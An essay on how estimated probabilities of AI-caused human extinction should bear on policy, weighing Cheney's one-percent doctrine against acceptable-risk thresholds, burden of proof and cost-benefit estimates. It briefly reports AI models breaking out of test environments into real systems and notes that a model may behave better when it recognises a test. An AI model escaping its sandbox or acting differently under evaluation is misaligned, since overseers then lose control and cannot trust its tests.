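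Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, made the best-known statement about a one percent chance of extinction. He said that extinction is so bad that, even with "only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, October 1, 2025). He applied the same standard to "less radical" catastrophes, such as the destruction of democracies.

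Bengio wanted independent third parties to examine the AI companies' safety methods, a much milder demand than a ban. He had also started a nonprofit, LawZero, with $30 million to build AI that could help keep other systems safe. He had explained his reasoning at greater length in an earlier essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. There he wrote that extinction needs special attention whatever its probability, if only to make sure that the probability is "infinitesimal". He wanted very strong evidence before anyone concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

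The essay also weighs benefits against risks, which Bengio says any rational decision has to do. Cheney's rule does not do this. Bengio accepts that AI may bring enormous gains, but suggests that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" in order to control the risks. He goes further in one passage, writing that if all countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could simply avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of creating uncontrolled human-level AI. That would be a drastic restriction based on a probability he leaves open, but he offers it as a hypothetical because he doesn't think such coordination exists.

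People can also argue from a small chance without calling it unacceptable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers had always worried more about climate change and did not know how worried to be about AI. But he reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

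Gowers's 0.1 percent is p × r, the amount by which the work lowers the risk, not the risk itself. If the chance of extinction is 50 percent, the mathematicians would have to remove one five-hundredth of it. If the chance is one percent, they would have to remove a tenth, which would be hard. The calculation shows that a modest chance of success would justify some of their time, but not that they would succeed. This is an ordinary expected-loss argument for a precaution that takes little effort. The philosopher Huw Price similarly favors a low bar for taking catastrophic dangers seriously.

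The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that gives no probability of extinction. The signers call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone could sign it whether they thought the chance of extinction was one percent or 90 percent. That probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it also means that the signatures alone don't show what the signers would support beyond making the risk a priority.

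### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 many more people learned that people building AI thought it might kill everyone. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed that a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

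Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. (*Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

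Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger's reply came weeks before a stock offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for a public relations blunder or an attempt to advertise the company's products through fear. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction by AI a story that the industry had imposed. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Marketing is a poor explanation for a resignation, and a company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan. A company's motives for talking about a danger are also weak evidence of how large the danger is.

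Axios explained the shock better. People inside an AI company can use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. But people outside heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

The companies had begun asking for restraint before Coxon resigned. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In July the two companies backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). Days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had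 to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

Amodei's case depends heavily on r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers used it to advance alignment. If he is right, a slowdown could pass the ordinary test even at a fairly low probability of extinction. But if the extra time would produce little progress on alignment, a high probability of extinction would not by itself make the slowdown worthwhile.

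Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also asked for a slowdown. Amodei thought the companies would need an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements.

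President Donald Trump rejected an AI slowdown. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) adds that he called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that won't happen. The first remark disputes C, the loss from slowing down, and the second disputes p, the probability of disaster. One can dispute both without any view on whether a small chance of extinction is tolerable. His administration had also taken at least one precaution. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two new models offline, and one returned in a limited form after the company added safeguards.

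Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, which goes much further than a slowdown. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the proposal on September 3, before Coxon resigned. On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would make the ban permanent. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. A week before it was unveiled, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, had judged that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major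 incident.

### Which probabilities go with which demands?

| Advocate | Chance of disaster | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | above 90% without a strong policy response | a halt to development |
| Irving, October 2026 | about 50% | a pause now |
| Amodei, September 2026 | 25% (his estimate in 2025) | slower progress |
| PauseAI | 14% once superintelligence exists | a pause |
| Bengio, October 2025 | "only" 1% | independent checks on companies |
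| Gowers, October 2026 | unsure | research |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | none given | "global priority" |
| Volker Türk, UN human rights chief, September 2026 | none given | "cast-iron guarantees" of safety |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | none given | a permanent ban on superintelligence |

Among people who give a number, those with higher estimates mostly make more drastic demands, as they should under the ordinary test. A halt gives up a great deal, so it generally takes a higher probability to justify than a research program does. But a high estimate doesn't always lead to a demand for a halt. Hubinger gave odds worse than one in ten and went on working at Anthropic.

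Amodei's demands grew as his view of the evidence changed. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes on a personal website, he wrote that a "credible risk of danger" was enough to justify significant sacrifices by Anthropic. He was warier of regulation, because it imposes sacrifices on many other people. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. Under Cheney's rule, a credible risk would already have justified the full response in January, and later evidence could not have strengthened the case.

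An argument closely resembles Cheney's rule only if it treats a chance of about one percent as enough to justify something drastic, such as a long worldwide halt, without weighing what would be lost. Bengio mentioned a one percent chance in his interview but didn't call for anything that drastic. MIRI does, but its argument doesn't rely on the chance being one percent.

Some arguments for the Sanders bill come closer to the one percent doctrine. Sanders asked whether people really want to develop a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Neither remark includes a probability, and a permanent ban is about as drastic as AI policy gets. Read literally, both remarks resemble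 Cheney's "one percent" if it means "we cannot rule it out". But people who leave out a number may still have a high one in mind. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supports the same bill because he thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. A critic who compares the bill to the one percent doctrine therefore has to specify which argument for the bill they mean.

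### When believers in a high risk say "even one percent"

In 2023 Bengio spoke of a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". When someone whose own estimate is that high says that even one percent would be unacceptable, he is usually trying to persuade people who find his estimate too high.

An advocate can reasonably fall back from a 30 percent chance of extinction to a one percent chance, but then has to show that the policy still makes sense at one percent. A defense lawyer argues in a similar way when she says that her client was not at the scene, and that even if he was, he acted in self-defense. The second argument has to work on its own, because the jury may consider it only after rejecting the first.

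A policy is worth its cost when the chance of extinction exceeds the break-even probability, C / (r × L), where C is the policy's cost, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the loss from extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that this threshold is 0.1 percent for compulsory safety tests and 5 percent for a permanent ban. An advocate who believes the chance is 30 percent should support both. If she is speaking to someone who believes it is one percent, she can fairly argue that even his estimate justifies the tests. But she can't say the same of the ban, which her estimate justifies and his doesn't. To persuade him to support the ban, she has to give him reasons to raise his estimate above 5 percent, or show that the ban would cost less or work better than he thinks.

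People can also move from one demand to another without changing the probability. A listener may agree that a one percent chance of extinction deserves attention and then be told that he has conceded the case for a ban. People can easily make this mistake with the 2023 statement. It is good evidence that many leading researchers take extinction seriously, and MIRI uses it for that purpose. But it is weak evidence that they want to halt development, since several of the signers ran companies that went on building more powerful systems.

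Members of MIRI have also used the fallback, though they went no lower than 10 percent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent, which they say is many experts' estimate. They propose a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs, monitor AI chips and restrict some research. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

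A halt is harder to justify at 10 percent than at 90, by more than the ninefold difference might suggest. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, preventing it gives up very little, because nobody would have lived to enjoy the benefits. If it would probably turn out well, preventing it gives up a great deal. Let G be the benefit of superintelligence that turns out well, and suppose for simplicity that a permanent ban would always work and that the only alternatives are extinction and success. Then the ban has these effects on average:

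- at 90 percent, it avoids a loss of 0.9 × L and gives up 0.1 × G
- at 10 percent, it avoids a loss of 0.1 × L and gives up 0.9 × G
- at 1 percent, it avoids a loss of 0.01 × L and gives up 0.99 × G

If the chance of extinction is 10 percent instead of 90 percent, the ratio of what the ban saves to what it gives up is 81 times smaller. At one percent, it is 891 times smaller. The ban may still pass at these lower chances if L is large enough, but passing at 90 percent doesn't show that it does.

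Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would end once superintelligence is safe, so it would delay G rather than give it up forever. That makes it easier to defend at a 10 percent chance of extinction than a permanent ban, though decades of delay would still matter to people with diseases that AI might have cured. They don't put numbers on the comparison, but they list the drawbacks of a halt, including the loss of useful AI capabilities, the end of the American lead in AI, and costs to industry and financial markets. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and conclude that racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous than any of these drawbacks.

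## Does calling a one percent risk unacceptable treat it as certain?

People can refuse a risk without exaggerating it. Scher and colleagues sound a little like Cheney when they call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and so does Bengio when he says the same of a one percent chance, but neither has to treat extinction as certain. Suppose a fairground inspector finds that a worn bolt gives a ride a one percent chance of a fatal accident each day. She closes the ride even though she thinks it most likely wouldn't kill anyone today. She is applying an *acceptable-risk threshold*, a probability of harm above which an activity may not go ahead.

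Where Cheney's rule sets the probability to 1, the inspector leaves it at 0.01 and compares it with a limit. The ride may run only if

p ≤ t

where p is the chance that the ride causes a fatal accident and t is the highest chance she will allow. If t is one in a million, the owner can reopen by replacing the bolt, which lowers p. He can also reopen by showing that she misjudged the bolt and that p was below one in a million all along. So safer design or better evidence can lift the restriction, and the owner has a reason to work on both.

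The inspector's rule does share a fault with Cheney's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set sharp boundaries. The inspector closes a ride whether its risk is one percent or 50 percent, but leaves open a ride just under the limit. A threshold can even be stricter than Cheney's rule in one respect, because the inspector ignores the owner's losses, whereas Cheney's rule, taken literally, still weighs the downsides of acting against the full loss.

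But a threshold usually requires much less of everyone else. An airline that has to keep the chance of a crash below a limit can't fly an unsafe plane, but the limit doesn't settle how many people the air force may kill to keep that plane on the ground. Cheney was deciding what a government could do to other people because of what they might be planning.

Bengio's remark makes good sense read as a threshold, since the independent checks he asked for could show that the chance was below one percent. He didn't say what limit he would set.

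### Price's low bar

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives a reason to set such limits lower for greater possible harms. He holds that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already doing. Price complains that the editors dismissed extinction without the expertise to show that it was improbable enough to dismiss, though he doesn't claim to know that they were wrong about it.

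His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen the problem six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. NASA officials objected to their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

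NASA's management told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. NASA's limit was strict, but the actual failure rate was about a thousand times higher. A limit gives little protection if the people who want to launch can also choose which estimate to believe.

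Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day, so about three serious accidents a year would be a rate of roughly one in 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The bound is certainly generous, because a one in 10 million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, compared with 0.000015 lives for the same chance of losing a plane with 150 people aboard.

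Price moves quickly here between the level of risk that deserves attention and the level that people should accept. A one in 10 million chance of extinction may be worth investigating but not enough to justify a ban.

### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a much lower limit. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him as saying that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which he gave a similar figure. He said that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million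 per year, and that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids.

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, based on his limit of one in 100 million per year. Whitworth had collected estimates of disaster from AI executives, including 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25 percent from Amodei. These estimates don't come with a time span, but Russell's multiples are right if they cover decades. Ten percent over a century is about 0.1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the limit, and 25 percent over 25 years is about one percent a year, or a million times the limit. Even if the executives were overestimating the danger a hundredfold, AI would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times over the limit. Someone who accepts Russell's limit can therefore be very unsure about p(doom) and still conclude that AI is too dangerous,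 so disputing the limit is a better way to challenge that conclusion than disputing the estimates.

A limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. If ten companies each run an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, each is under a one percent limit, but the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 5 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organizations judge their models by *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. A company that compares its model with a rival's equally dangerous one can conclude that its own adds almost no risk.

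AI companies mostly don't use numerical limits on risk. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks with *capability thresholds*, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. One threshold is "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that this phrase identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. The threshold also can't be used to determine whether a model meets a limit like Russell's.

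Russell's limit is extremely strict, but he isn't treating extinction as certain. He thinks people can build safe superintelligence, though only by a long and difficult path that the industry isn't following. In October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until developers could build it safely.

### An asteroid at one percent

Asteroid experts act on a one percent risk without treating it as certain. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories around the world, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. Under SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), IAWN issues a warning if an asteroid more than 10 meters wide has more than a one percent chance of hitting Earth. If such an asteroid is more than 50 meters wide and might hit within 50 years, the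 space agencies also start planning possible missions to it. Planning for emergencies on the ground starts only above 10 percent, for an asteroid more than 20 meters wide that might hit within 20 years. SMPAG chose one percent for warnings as a compromise between being overly alarmist and warning people too late.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. A month later it became the first asteroid to require a formal warning. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3 percent chance of impact and a width of 40 to 90 meters, enough to cause blast damage as far as 50 kilometers away. In the same notice, IAWN told governments that there was almost a 99 percent chance of a safe miss. It added that more observations might raise the estimate to a couple of tens of percent, but would more likely bring it back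 below one percent.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 1.2% | the estimate passes the warning level |
| January 29 | 1.3% | formal warning |
| January 31 | 1.3% | space agencies decide it is too early for immediate action |
| February 5 | 1.6% | space agencies decide it is premature to recommend missions |
| February 18 | 3.1% | astronomers keep observing |
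| February 19 | 1.5% | astronomers keep observing |
| February 20 | 0.28% | astronomers keep observing |
| February 24 | 0.004% | all-clear |

The 3.1 percent was the highest chance of impact that NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a slightly lower peak of 2.8 percent and explains that estimates often rise like this before they fall sharply. If a key is in one of 100 drawers, the chance that it is in the top drawer is one percent. After you search 60 other drawers without finding it, the chance is 2.5 percent. If you then find the key in another drawer, the chance falls to zero. Astronomers ruled out possible orbits in the same way, and the orbits that hit Earth made up a growing share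 of those left until they were ruled out too.

Under Cheney's rule, governments would have had to respond in late January as if the asteroid were certain to hit somewhere between the eastern Pacific and South Asia. That could have justified immediately building a spacecraft to deflect it. Instead, SMPAG monitored the estimate and planned to meet again by early May, or sooner if the danger grew. IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025) records a decision to notify governments again if the chance passed 10 percent or fell below one percent. Governments lost very little by waiting for better data, because the possible impact was nearly eight years away.

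The miss doesn't by itself prove that this response was wise. But if the asteroid had been on course to hit Earth, the estimated chance of impact would have kept rising, and governments would have gone on to plan missions and emergency measures years before impact. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at about 60 meters (Barbee, 2025), so it was big enough to call for mission planning if the chance had stayed above one percent.

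The one percent level for the asteroid, like Price's bar, limited how much danger could be ignored. It did not limit an activity, because no human activity was creating the danger. Regulators could use both kinds of limit for AI, with a low level of risk that triggers tests and a higher one that stops development. Their job would be harder than that of the astronomers, who could expect to improve their estimate with each clear night.

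### Who has to prove what?

When nobody knows whether a risk is above the limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The Bush administration put it on Saddam Hussein, and many people who want strict AI policy put it on developers. Russell told the US Senate that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a regulator set the acceptable level of risk and that developers present a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that they are staying below it.

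A developer is in a much better position to meet this burden than Saddam was, because it can test and redesign its product. A developer that fails has to keep its product off the market for now but can try again with better evidence, while a government that fails to prove it has no weapons may face an invasion.

Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms do the opposite with possible heart attacks, accepting many false positives to avoid a false negative. By this reasoning, people who want to start a war should have to prove that the danger is real, since a mistaken war can kill many thousands, and people who want to release a machine that might kill everyone should have to show that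 it won't. So someone can consistently reject Cheney's reasoning about Iraq and demand proof of safety from AI companies.

The difference between developers and states gets smaller once countries enforce a ban on each other. If a treaty forbids large training runs, a government accused of hiding a data center has to prove a negative, as Saddam had to. The AI chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would at least give an innocent government a way to show that it is complying.

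### Do states have a legal duty to act?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument requires only that the probability isn't zero. The three law professors accept that scientists disagree about the probability, and they write that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim that it is high.

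They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence. They also interpret the right to life in human rights law as requiring states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that the two principles together create a duty to regulate AI, which they think existing laws don't fulfill. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people but doesn't directly address extinction.

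The step about the precautionary principle is the easiest to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal scope is still debated, and a government that doesn't accept it as binding law will not accept the duty either. Even a government that accepted the duty could regulate AI with anything from safety tests to a ban. It couldn't choose among these just by knowing that the probability of extinction is above zero, since almost any powerful technology has some chance of causing a disaster. It would still need either an acceptable-risk threshold or a comparison of costs and benefits.

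### Can anyone prove that AI is safe?

A developer might object that nobody can prove the absence of an unprecedented danger. Doing so by testing would be difficult. If a system goes through n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would therefore take about 30 million trials without a failure, and if a failure meant extinction, even one would be unacceptable.

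Nuclear engineers can't run reactors for 10 million years, so they calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of the parts. If a meltdown requires two pumps to fail, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of both failing is one in a million. But this works only if the engineers know the parts and know that one failure doesn't make the other more likely. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts in this way, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

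*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that full safety cases were not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. It still recommends that the project stop at a checkpoint if its technical teams can't make a safety case, whether because the system is unsafe or because the science isn't ready. Price says that rough probabilities are normal in risk management. The *Challenger* engineers, for example, had no large set of trials to rely on, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

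These replies justify making developers wait, but they don't show that the wait will ever end. If no possible evidence would satisfy the regulator, the threshold is a permanent ban, and the probability has no more effect on the decision than it did under Cheney's rule. Advocates of a threshold therefore need to say what evidence would be enough. Russell told Whitworth that nobody should get on the plane without being "absolutely sure" that everyone had done their job. That is impossible, but his limit of one in 100 million is only very hard to meet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring safety cases could encourage companies to release models in phases. Phased releases would let regulators gather evidence on weaker systems, whose failures people could survive.

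### What would a limit give up?

A simple limit on risk also leaves out the benefits of whatever it forbids. Many patients agree to heart surgery with a 2 percent chance of killing them, though they would not board a plane with a 2 percent chance of crashing. They accept the surgery because going without it is more dangerous.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent a million deaths from disease each year, and that a one-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction from one in 10,000 to Russell's one in 100 million. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay would save about 800,000 lives on average but lose a million to disease. Russell's limit would require the delay even though the ordinary test would reject it. If the risk had started at one percent, the delay would save about 80 million lives on average, and the ordinary test would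 favor it too.

British safety regulation has a partial answer, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends for AI. People who create a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", so they must keep reducing it until the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, costs can affect how much further an operator has to reduce the risk.

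*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's policy that has a similar structure. The company promises to stop development if a model reaches the policy's "critical" threshold and the company can't reduce the danger. Below that threshold, it weighs benefits against risks.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* presents the British rule as a way around the problem that extinction seems infinitely bad, so that even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else. However, the rule works only if regulators treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss. If the loss were infinite, no sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to even the slightest reduction in risk.

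Consent is another reason to make the limit for AI stricter than the one patients accept for surgery. A patient agrees to the operation, but a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. Russell asked Whitworth who gives developers the right "to make the human race go extinct without asking us". The question is fair, but a delay would also affect people who never agreed to it, including patients who would have lived if a cure had come sooner.

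## How much sacrifice can a one percent chance of extinction justify?

A limit on risk leaves out what people give up to stay below it. The ordinary test, p × r × L > C, includes that, and it can still justify enormous sacrifices with p left at one percent. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If AI has a one percent chance of killing them all, and a policy removes a tenth of that risk, the policy saves

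0.01 × 0.1 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million lives

on average, which matches Gowers's figure of more than eight million.

Covid-19 caused more than seven million recorded deaths, so the policy is worth slightly more than preventing all of them. But 8.2 million is an average over very different outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the policy makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. People who accept a large sacrifice on these terms must expect that it will almost certainly prove unnecessary.

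Setting p to 1 would raise the apparent benefit to 820 million lives. A policy that caused 50 million deaths would then pass easily, though it fails the ordinary test by a wide margin. A policy that caused one million deaths passes either way, so its supporters don't need to treat extinction as certain.

### What is a one percent risk worth in money?

Most precautions cost money rather than lives, so governments need a way to compare the two. They use the *value of a statistical life*, the sum people pay per death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a safety measure that lowers their own chance of dying by one in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million and avoid one death on average. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain that economists infer such payments from surveys, from sales of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and from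 the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at a round $10 million. Avoiding a one percent risk of death from extinction is then worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000. The figure is less absurd than it sounds, because people would be paying to protect the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more, and could spread the payments over a decade or two. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

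Still, the multiplication becomes less reliable as the risk grows, so what people pay for smoke alarms is a poor guide to what they would pay to remove a large risk. By the same arithmetic, someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and hardly anyone has $10 million. Even paying $100,000 to avoid a one percent chance would force many families to sell their homes, and each thousand dollars would be harder to give up than the one before.

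Whole populations are harder still. A family can borrow from a bank or sell its house to another family, but humanity has nobody to borrow from or sell to. At $100,000 each, 8.2 billion people would pay $820 trillion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the total wealth of the world at $487 trillion, so people would be paying more than everything they own to remove a one percent risk. (Part of the trouble is that $10 million is an American figure, and most people are much poorer than Americans.)

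The same work puts the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's wealth and a $600 trillion estimate from the judge Richard Posner. One percent of that is about $5.4 trillion, roughly 1/150 of $820 trillion. But the world's wealth is a strange measure of extinction, since it includes property but not people's lives. Money is more useful for judging whether a moderate expense is worthwhile than for valuing the lives of everyone on Earth.

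The method may also undervalue extinction. It treats a one percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one percent of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to carry on.

### A package that costs $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these difficulties by considering a modest expense and a small reduction in risk. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they assume that the package would lower the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Their calculation runs as follows:

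- A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each of 330 million Americans gets a reduction in risk of about 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and each year of waiting reduces its value by 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion today.

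The package passes, even though the calculation counts only people in the United States. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Counting future generations would raise the total, because extinction would also prevent them from being born. But even without them, the 80 percent of the benefit that goes to Americans alive today is worth about $517 billion, which is more than the package costs.

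The weakest number here is the estimated 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. Their careful guess is that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. If the true reduction were 0.06 points, the benefit would fall to about $388 billion and the package would fail a cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions.

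Most of the package's money would go to preventing pandemics, which the paper argues is worthwhile just to avoid another Covid. AI would get up to $10 billion, which is much easier to justify than the whole package. Under the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If the risk from AI is one percent, the spending would have to remove only about 1/650 of that risk.

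### How much more than that?

Jones tries to work out how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of extinction if AI is coming anyway. In his main case, AI has a one percent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national output would remove half of what can be removed. Each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before it.

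In Jones's model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best amount falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk instead of half. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between zero and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or the spending achieved too little.

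These percentages look too high by Jones's own valuation. At $85,000 of output per person, spending 15.8 percent for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Removing the entire one percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, and this spending removes only a third of it, a benefit of about $33,000. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the best level of spending in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

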